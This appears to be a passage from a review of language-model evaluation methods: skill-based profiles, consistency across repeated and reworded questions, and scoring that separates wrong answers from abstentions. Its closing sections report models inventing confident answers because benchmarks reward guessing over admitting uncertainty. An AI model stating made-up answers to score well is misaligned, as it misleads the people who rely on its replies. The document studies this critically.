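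Three annotators with engineering degrees checked the tags on 780 item-skill pairs, and a majority of annotators accepted 83.6% of the pairs. They judged only whether the listed skills were necessary, so the check could not detect missing ones. Some of the cluster names also fit loosely. Arda and colleagues give two examples from a cluster of 451 items called "Quadratic Formula", and neither requires the quadratic formula. One asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges. The annotators saw revised names, so the 83.6% doesn't apply to the original labels.

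The profiles were very stable when the researchers retrained SkillEval from different random starting points. Each skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a neural model with untagged abilities, the correlation was about 0, and rotating its results to match as closely as possible raised it only to between 0.10 and 0.43. However, all the SkillEval runs used the same Q-matrix, so the 0.96 shows only that the profiles are stable for one set of skill tags. A different set could produce different profiles that are just as stable.

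### How much the profiles add to accuracy

Arda and colleagues compared predictions using AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On items that had appeared in training, with some models' answers held back, SkillEval scored 81.7 and the ordinary two-parameter model, which gives each language model a single ability, scored 86.2.

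The comparison between one ability and a hundred skills is uneven, because the two-parameter model learned each item's difficulty and discrimination from thousands of answers, while SkillEval had to infer them from the text. The two-parameter model cannot predict answers to new items because it has no parameters for them. SkillEval scored 72.2 at this task, against about 75 for IRTNet. SkillEval did better than IRTNet at predicting how models would compare on a whole benchmark. Its predicted scores on new MATH items correlated with the real ones at 0.98, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet.

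The paper's appendix contains a more direct test. A skill estimate might predict success on items with that skill only because strong models do well on everything, so the researchers removed the part of the relationship that ordinary accuracy could explain. They also repeated some of the tests with the tags shuffled among items of the same benchmark.

| Accuracy already taken into account | Remaining correlation between skill estimates and new results | Same, with shuffled tags |
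|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

More than half of the 0.35 remains after shuffling, so most of it probably reflects which benchmark an item came from. The tags add a little to the five benchmark scores but almost nothing to the subtask scores, which anyone can calculate by grouping the items as the benchmarks' creators did. BBH, for instance, already has a subtask for puzzles about who is lying. For these five benchmarks, a list of subtask accuracies seems to contain nearly all the predictive information in the skill profiles. Named skills could be more useful for a benchmark without subtasks.

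### Choosing models and testing new ones

Skill profiles can still be useful for routing, or sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On 1,905 new questions, the models SkillEval chose answered correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% for IRTNet's choices, 62.1% for a simple method that looked up the ten most similar training questions, and 61.6% for the strongest single model. When the router instead chose the cheapest model with a predicted chance of answering correctly above 80%, it matched the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of the computing cost.

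These gains depended on having training items from the same benchmarks. When Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of training, the router did no better than the strongest model on MuSR. On IFEval it scored 41.0%, below picking models at random (43.7%) and far below the strongest model (73.1%). Fourteen of the skills in IFEval had no training items, but that cannot fully explain the low score, because most IFEval items involved only skills that did have them.

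Adaptive testing also reduced the number of questions needed, at least for predicting scores. The researchers kept the trained network fixed and estimated profiles for 200 new models. At each step, they chose the question with the most uncertain outcome, giving extra weight to questions that involve several skills. After 20 such questions, predicted benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, the same as after 100 random questions. Assuming an average profile, without asking any questions, gave an error of 9.5 points.

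Twenty questions may be enough to predict a model's benchmark scores, but estimating its profile across a hundred skills takes many more. After 100 adaptive questions, the skill estimates had a correlation of only 0.53 with those based on all 7,618 available answers. After 500 questions, the correlation was 0.66.

### Letting the answers correct the tags

SkillEval tags each item from its text. The researchers used the models' answers to help choose the clustering method and the number of clusters, but the answers cannot correct an individual tag. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, March 2026) treats such tags as a first guess and uses the answers to revise them. The study covered 2,765 models and 903 items from the hardest level of MATH. A program grouped the items into 28 clusters by the similarity of their questions and solutions,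 and each cluster became a skill. The method then gave every cell of this initial Q-matrix a 90% prior probability of being right.

Fitting DINA with 28 skills is difficult because there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible profiles. Liu and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their algorithm goes through the cells one at a time and calculates how much better the model would fit the answers if that test-taker had that skill, or if that item required it. It draws a new value with the corresponding probability, updates the slip and guess rates, and repeats.

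Some of the revisions make sense mathematically. One item asks for the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. It was tagged "range of functions" based on its text, and the revision based on the answers added "solve equations", which the solution does require. Another item asks about two quadratic equations that share a root. Its original tag was "complex numbers", probably because the solution passes through r³ = 1. The revised tags are "solve equations" and "range of functions", which fit better because the problem needs no substantial calculation with complex numbers.

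"Mastery" is much weaker here than in the triangle example. On average, a model with all the skills for an item still failed it about half of the time, and a model lacking at least one solved it 15% of the time. In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items and somewhat similar noise (70% success with the skills and 30% without), the method got about 98% of individual masteries right. But it recovered the complete profile for only about 60% of test-takers, because an error on any of the 30 skills makes the profile wrong.

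A model's average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its accuracy, so any new information must be in how its mastery varies from skill to skill. Qwen models were strong on nearly all the skills. DeepSeek models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 on vector operations. Surprisingly, Llama 2 models had higher mastery and accuracy than the newer Llama 3 models. This may be an artefact, because Liu and colleagues had removed every model with an accuracy below 5%, and the remaining Llama 2 models may be unrepresentative.

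### Skills within one subject

Experts can supervise the list of skills more easily when the test covers only one subject. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 mathematical abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as geometry or functions, and others are thinking processes, such as multi-step problem solving, adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers often use. A language model proposed the abilities and tagged the test items with them, while experts reviewed the whole list and spot-checked 10% of the tags.

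The researchers tested 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks and estimated the abilities separately on each. For 19 of the 35 abilities, all three benchmarks had more than ten items. For 14 of those 19, the estimates had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. This agreement is encouraging, but the analysis did not control for overall accuracy, and a model that is good at mathematics in general will have high estimates everywhere. Abilities with fewer than ten items gave weak results even within one benchmark.

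Zhang and colleagues also report AUCs of 80 to 89 for new items from the same benchmark and 77 to 86 for items from another one, compared with 50 for a single-ability baseline. The baseline could not rank the new items because it gave them all the same default difficulty, and so predicted the same chance of success on each. Tags can rank items just by marking topics that are hard for every model. SkillEval's adaptive-testing experiment shows how large this effect can be. Its AUC for individual models was 68 when every model had the same average profile, and rose only to 69 after each had answered 7,618 questions. A high AUC on new items is therefore weak evidence that the profiles capture differences between models.

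*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on 70 financial concepts from China's accountancy examination. Experts wrote three questions for each concept, and every model answered each question ten times. A model counted as having mastered a concept when its estimated mastery was above 0.9. GLM4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, mastered 40 concepts with an accuracy of 63%, while ByteDance's Doubao-256k mastered only 34 with an accuracy of 84%.

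The two measures can disagree because the spread of errors across concepts matters. GLM4's errors seem to have been concentrated in a minority of concepts, which an accountant could learn to avoid, while Doubao's were spread across more. But with only three questions per concept, a few scattered mistakes can make a model look ignorant of many topics. Kuang and colleagues checked two concepts that the method said Claude 3.5 had not mastered, and found that it had answered all six questions wrong. That supports the diagnosis, though counting wrong answers would have given the same result. The method's 94% predictive accuracy is less informative, because it was reconstructing the answers it had been fitted to.

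It is simpler to skip the Q-matrix and fit an ordinary two-parameter model to each topic. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, by Luo, Wu and colleagues, did this for 80 language models and 1,100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-5 led in 8 of 11 topics. Claude 3 Opus ranked 23rd overall but came first in social science and communication. With this many models, though, luck may have helped decide which one led a single topic.

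### Rating items on fixed scales

In all these methods, the estimates for a model depend partly on which other models took the test. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating the items on scales that don't depend on anyone's answers. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual an item is and how much material it contains. A written rubric with examples defines each level. For instance, a question asking where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

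GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, and agreement between GPT-4o and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. To find a model's level on a scale, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. For each level, they select the items with that demand on the scale and no higher demand on any other.
2. They calculate how often the model solves them.
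3. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to these success rates and take the area under it as the model's ability.

The area roughly equals the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning therefore solves about half of the level-4 items, and its score doesn't change when stronger models are released.

A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. On four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning, its accuracy was 91% on GSM8K, 62% on the easy version of OlymMATH, 59% on GPQA and 13% on the hard version of OlymMATH. The demand ratings of the benchmarks' items could explain these differences. Typical GSM8K items are rated 2 or less for reasoning, while typical hard OlymMATH items are rated around 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than easy OlymMATH but much more scientific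 knowledge.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained a predictor for each of 15 models, using the ratings to estimate the model's chance of success on a new item. The AUC was 84 for new items from familiar tasks, 81 for new tasks and 75 for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. This is good evidence that the ratings capture what makes items hard, even in unfamiliar material. It is weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the predictors used the ratings directly, without the 18 ability levels.

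The scales are less reliable at the top because the item bank has very few good items at level 5 or above. To fit the curves, the researchers assume that every model fails completely at level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 are therefore mostly extrapolated. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also far behind today's best, and measuring current models properly would require harder items and longer scales.

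### Who chooses the skills

Choosing the columns of the Q-matrix limits which differences between models can show up. An exam syllabus is a reasonable choice for accounting, where the profession has already agreed on what its members should know, but there is no such agreement about reasoning. SkillEval left most of the decision to GPT-4o-mini, but instructed it not to use broad labels such as "problem solving".

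The labels depend on whether the tagger is given the solutions. Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini tag 2,470 items again, with and without solutions. The two sets of labels had an overlap of 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.73 for two runs without solutions. Another language model, used to judge the labels, rated neither set better overall. So the same test can have two quite different but equally defensible Q-matrices, and it is unclear how much the resulting profiles would differ.

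Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the ADeLe study, say that some human skill categories, such as reasoning and comprehension, suit machines, while working memory and processing speed reveal little about AI systems. They also added scales for difficulties that human ability tests don't usually separate out. A model may solve a famous puzzle from memory, so ADeLe rates how unusual each item is. It also rates volume, because ten easy additions marked as a single item are harder than one, though they require no better arithmetic. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

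The main argument for human categories is that people have to act on the results. Knowing that a model is weak in pharmacology can help a hospital, but a low value on IRTNet's 140th dimension doesn't help anyone choose a model. However, IRTNet predicts results on new items better, which suggests that the named skills miss some regularities in how models behave. For example, a human tagger would have put all the bAbI items about wolves and mice under deduction and missed the models' preferences for particular animals.

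## Asking the same thing again and in other words

A skill profile is only as reliable as the marks it is based on, and most of those marks come from a single attempt. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Repetitions Matter?* that leaderboards often rely on single runs too, even though the answers are partly random. Asking the same question several times shows how consistent a model is, and asking it in different forms shows whether success depends on the details of one version.

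### One success or all of them

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts in two ways. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is called pass@k, and the chance that all k are correct is pass^k. If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The first measure suits tasks where someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The second suits a tool that has to work every time, such as an agent that issues refunds.

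Three attempts per item clearly separate the two imaginary models from earlier that had the same expected accuracy on six items:

| Model | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves four items, never the other two | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Two-in-three chance on every item | 67% | 96% | 30% |

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from n attempts at an item, of which c were correct. The standard estimators count the possible groups of k attempts:

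pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right and k is 4. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from the six, and 5 of them contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four contains a right answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

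Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 48% here, overestimates pass^4 on average. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of two attempts, its observed success rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. Squaring these rates and averaging the results gives 37.5%. The true pass^2 is 25%, which is also what the counting formula gives on average.

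The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over all items. Raising the overall accuracy to the power k would instead underestimate it, giving 30% for the model that reliably solves four items out of six.

*Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on programming tasks. The average pass rate of individual runs was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks that a model could handle without retries. The gap was largest for models with middling performance, as the formulas predict. A model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails can't be very inconsistent.

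### Two ways to reach 92%

A pass^16 of about 92% can come from a model that is right 99.5% of the time on every question (0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.92), or from one that gets the same 92% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time.

The two models need different remedies. Asking the first model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its failure rate from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 13,000. The second would give the same wrong answers all three times, so its users need to know which questions not to ask it. Single-attempt accuracy would differ between the two models (99.5% against 92%), but the evaluator needs item-by-item results to identify the questions the second model gets wrong.

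Kim, Gu and colleagues found failures of the second kind in three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They tested the models on school mathematics problems whose numbers could be changed. On some problems, the models failed mainly on particular versions rather than at random.

This concentration makes rare failures easier to measure. Normally an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without an error to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. By sampling mostly from the versions that were likely to fail, Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156.

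### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark built around consistency. The name is a play on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the questions are meant to be easy. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic capabilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

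The benchmark measures whether a model solves a task and slight variations of it every time, so it is more like pass^k than pass@k.

When a benchmark includes variations of each question, even accuracy and consistency together may not show what kind of failure is behind a result. A benchmark might have 100 families, each with four variants of one question. A model with a 98% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four variants right in about 92 families. So would a model that always failed one prompt in each of eight families and no others, and its accuracy would also be 98%. To distinguish the first model's occasional slips from the second's eight specific weaknesses, an evaluator needs the results for individual prompts.

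Google reports that leading models have improved significantly on the benchmark over the past six months. To keep it difficult, the company is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but questions chosen because models fail them will exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity’s First Exam, un test per l’affidabilità degli LLM* (2026), from an Italian journalism site, adds that 544 prompts cannot cover all everyday uses and that results published by Google are not an independent evaluation.

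### Answers that change from day to day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a longer test in the summer of 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Consistency was one of five criteria, along with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility.

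Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes several of the errors. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. When asked for the year, various chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

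Gemini made a more unusual mistake on 4 August, when it gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Most answers to this question were correct, so a single test would probably have missed the error.

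A changed answer on a different day is harder to interpret than a changed answer a minute later. Chance may be responsible, but the company may also have updated the chatbot, or the chatbot may have found a different web page. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Some corrected themselves within days, often citing the articles. Those changes were improvements, whereas a chatbot that named Starmer every day until December would be consistent even if that answer had gone out of date.

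Repeating the same question without a long delay gives a cleaner measure of how much answers vary by chance. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false, using the same prompt ten times per claim. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Such disagreement can be a sign of uncertainty. Overall accuracy was about 80%. The headline's D grade comes from a correction for guessing, which counts 50% as zero and so turns 80% into 60%.

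### Four ways to vary a question

Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers one exact wording. The tester has to vary the question to find out whether the model knows the fact in the stronger sense, meaning that it gives the fact in every reasonable wording. The main kinds of variation differ in what the model needs to carry over from one version to the next.

| Variation | Original | Variant | What the two share |
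|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What is the capital of Australia? | Which city is Australia's capital? | The fact and the answer |
| Changed numbers | 17 × 23 | 18 × 24 | The method |
| Reversed relation | What is the capital of Australia? | Which country has Canberra as its capital? | The fact |
| Definition against application | What is a partition of a set? | List every partition of a set of three objects. | The concept |

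Paraphrasing a prompt can affect even comparisons between models, though it ought to make no difference. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models are when they invent alien creatures, tested five rewordings of its prompt. It then recommended using the exact original wording and not comparing scores or rankings across wordings. Factual questions may be less sensitive to wording than this creativity test. Still, the finding suggests that using a fixed prompt makes results comparable but doesn't ensure that they hold for other wordings.

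Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model has a method for solving it or has memorised the answer, perhaps because the question was in its training data. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

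Part of the decline with new numbers may reflect harder arithmetic, since a template can turn an easy sum into an awkward one. The models are also two years old. Later results from Kim and colleagues show a narrower weakness. Capable models solve nearly all versions of such problems but have pockets of repeated failure.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, tested whether models that know a fact can also state it in reverse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother), but when given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. Models trained on invented facts of the form "A is B" were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one when asked the reverse question.

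The training experiment rules out the obvious explanation for the celebrity results, which is that the internet contains many more pages about Tom Cruise than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Models could reverse a fact when the original statement was in the prompt, but often failed when they had to recall the fact from training. Many current chatbots can search the web for an unfamiliar name, so anyone repeating this test today would need to turn search off.

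### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between defining a concept and using it. The paper first explains why short exams work for people. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the misunderstanding.

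Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation f*. A keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any interpretation a human might have that agrees with f* on the whole set must be f*. Passing a keystone test therefore proves that a person understands the concept, but not that a language model does if the model can misunderstand it in ways no human would. They call a model's understanding "potemkin", after the fake Potemkin villages, if the model passes the keystone test but gets other examples wrong.

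The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers scored how well it used the concept in three tasks.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Lowest | Highest |
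|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

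The paper itself gives 55% for the first task because it doubles the error rate, so that 100% corresponds to guessing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look worse than they are. The undoubled rate is easier to read, but the post also halves the rates for the other two tasks. According to the paper's description, only the first rate was doubled, so the 40% figures for the other two should stand.

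The post's better objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so reciting a definition is a poor test of understanding even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so their claim about human understanding remains an assumption. The post's author still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

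Item response theory suggests another way to look at the results. Nearly every model could define nearly every concept, so the definitions were easy items, and it is normal to solve easy items while failing harder ones. The order of difficulty may be strange, though. Most people can probably recognise a rhyme long before they can define a rhyme scheme, and for these models the order was reversed. An exam that relies on the human order would then overestimate a model, whether or not one calls the result an illusion of understanding.

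Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models were consistent. They had each model produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. Going by the post's conversion to plain rates, GPT-4o rejected its own examples 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so only 2% of the time. Reasoning seems to make models more consistent, but a model that consistently misunderstood a concept would also pass this check.

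*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice altered definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled in the missing words from their background knowledge. In other cases, a model identified the problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. These models apparently had the knowledge but didn't apply it to the definition they were given.

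### Missing knowledge or sensitivity to wording?

When a model answers one version of a question and fails another, chance is the first explanation to rule out. A model with an 11-in-12 chance of success on both versions would still make at least one mistake in six attempts at the second version about 41% of the time. Six correct answers out of six on the original and five out of six on the variant are therefore no evidence of a difference, while six on the original and none on the variant are strong evidence of one.

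If the difference is real, it helps to test several facts with several wordings and see which combinations fail. The results below are invented. The third wording comes from Fierro and colleagues and could change a model's answer from Berlin to Hamburg.

| Country | "The capital of … is" | "Which city is the capital of …?" | "The city which is the capital of … is called" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
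| Germany | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kiribati | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is all zeros, so its wording is a problem regardless of which capitals the model has learned. The row for Kiribati is also all zeros, most likely because the model hasn't learned that capital. The other failure on Kenya fits neither pattern and may be chance, so the tester should repeat the question before drawing any conclusion.

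This method works well for paraphrases because the required answer stays the same. A variant with changed numbers or a changed application may be harder than the original, so a failure may show that the model has reached the limit of its ability. Variants as hard as the original make good controls, and testers can check their difficulty by looking at how other models do on them. For reversed facts, testers can put the original statement in the prompt to see whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or failed to reason about it.

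The distinction matters to a developer who wants to fix the model and has to decide whether to add information or train the model on more varied wordings. It matters less to a patient who happens to use the wrong wording, because the answer is wrong either way.

### Would people pass the same tests?

People are inconsistent too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. In a typical question, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the person has to say where Chicago is now (to Ali's left). People's first and second answers were moderately consistent, more so for some types of question than others, so some of their errors were probably stable misconceptions and others were slips.

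The researchers repeated only the questions that people had got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often people get a question wrong after answering it correctly, which lowers pass^k. Measuring that fairly would be difficult because someone who is asked for 17 × 23 six times in a row will remember their first answer, whereas a language model normally starts afresh. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction. For example, someone may read a foreign language better than they speak it.

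The claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't requires a human comparison, so Mancoridis and colleagues' study needed one. The comparison is less important for deciding whether to rely on a model. If a chatbot gives an outdated benefit rate one day in ten, anyone who asks on that day gets the wrong figure, however often a human adviser would make the same mistake.

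## Counting wrong answers and "I don't know" separately

A chatbot that says it doesn't know the current benefit rate is more useful than one that gives a wrong figure, because the person asking can look elsewhere. Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k count both replies as failures. In the six-item example, model B declined the Kiribati question even though a guess could have raised its score and could not have lowered it.

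Examiners have long dealt with this by taking away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms with p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

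p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Accuracy is the case where L is 0, so any guess with some chance of success is worth making. A penalty of one third suits questions with four options, because blind guessing then gains nothing on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists several examinations that have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. (It also gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

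With a penalty of 1, the result is the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Model A's net score is 33 and model B's is 50, although their accuracies are equal.

### Two more right answers, 49 more wrong ones

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president. A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller models:

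| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Per hundred questions, it gave two more right answers but also 49 more wrong ones, which few people would accept from a source of facts. If each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, o4-mini scores lower.

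A net score of −4 is still poor. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right only 46% of the time, so at L = 1 it would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

These figures also don't show which model knows more, since gpt-5-thinking-mini might have got some of the questions it left unanswered right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran the comparison again, first without and then with an instruction to guess when unsure. Without the instruction, the newer model, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%, so the newer model's lower accuracy had come from not guessing when unsure.

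GPT-5-mini's caution was mostly sensible. In the first run, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When instructed to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, also try to explain why models make up answers. They start with pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that pretraining leads models to make some false statements even if every statement in the text is true.

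The proof turns a model that writes statements into one that judges them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half of them random errors. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and count how often this is wrong. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

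Here |V| is the number of valid replies and |E| the number of erroneous ones. The ratio is small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the true text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero.

A model can learn to judge spelling from its patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model cannot judge a birthday that was missing from its training text. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an old idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur once, then about 20% of birthday questions from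 the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A model that states dates as readily as its training text does will get nearly all of these wrong.

The precise version of this result subtracts a further term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers the guaranteed error rate by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and by about half a point with a billion.

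This gives a lower limit for one type of error in models that have had only pretraining, but it does not make false answers inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and never gives a false answer. Its δ is large because it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. The result also does not cover every invented fact. Academic references tend to appear in many places, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because neural networks store such details poorly.

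Developers could teach models to abstain during the training that follows pretraining, but benchmarks discourage this, which is the second half of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA and SWE-bench (a programming test). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an invented answer could still score higher than an honest refusal.

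The incentive is real, but the survey doesn't measure how strongly it affects developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers will sometimes accept a lower accuracy score.

### Putting the penalty in the question

When markers penalise wrong answers without stating the penalty in advance, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and whether a cautious model scores well depends on the penalty the marker chose. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself.

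In their experiment, they described the rule as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the penalty system with L = t/(1 − t), so the best strategy is the same.

They tested four models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check for made-up answers. For the check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell below shows the score without the check, followed by the score with it.

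| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
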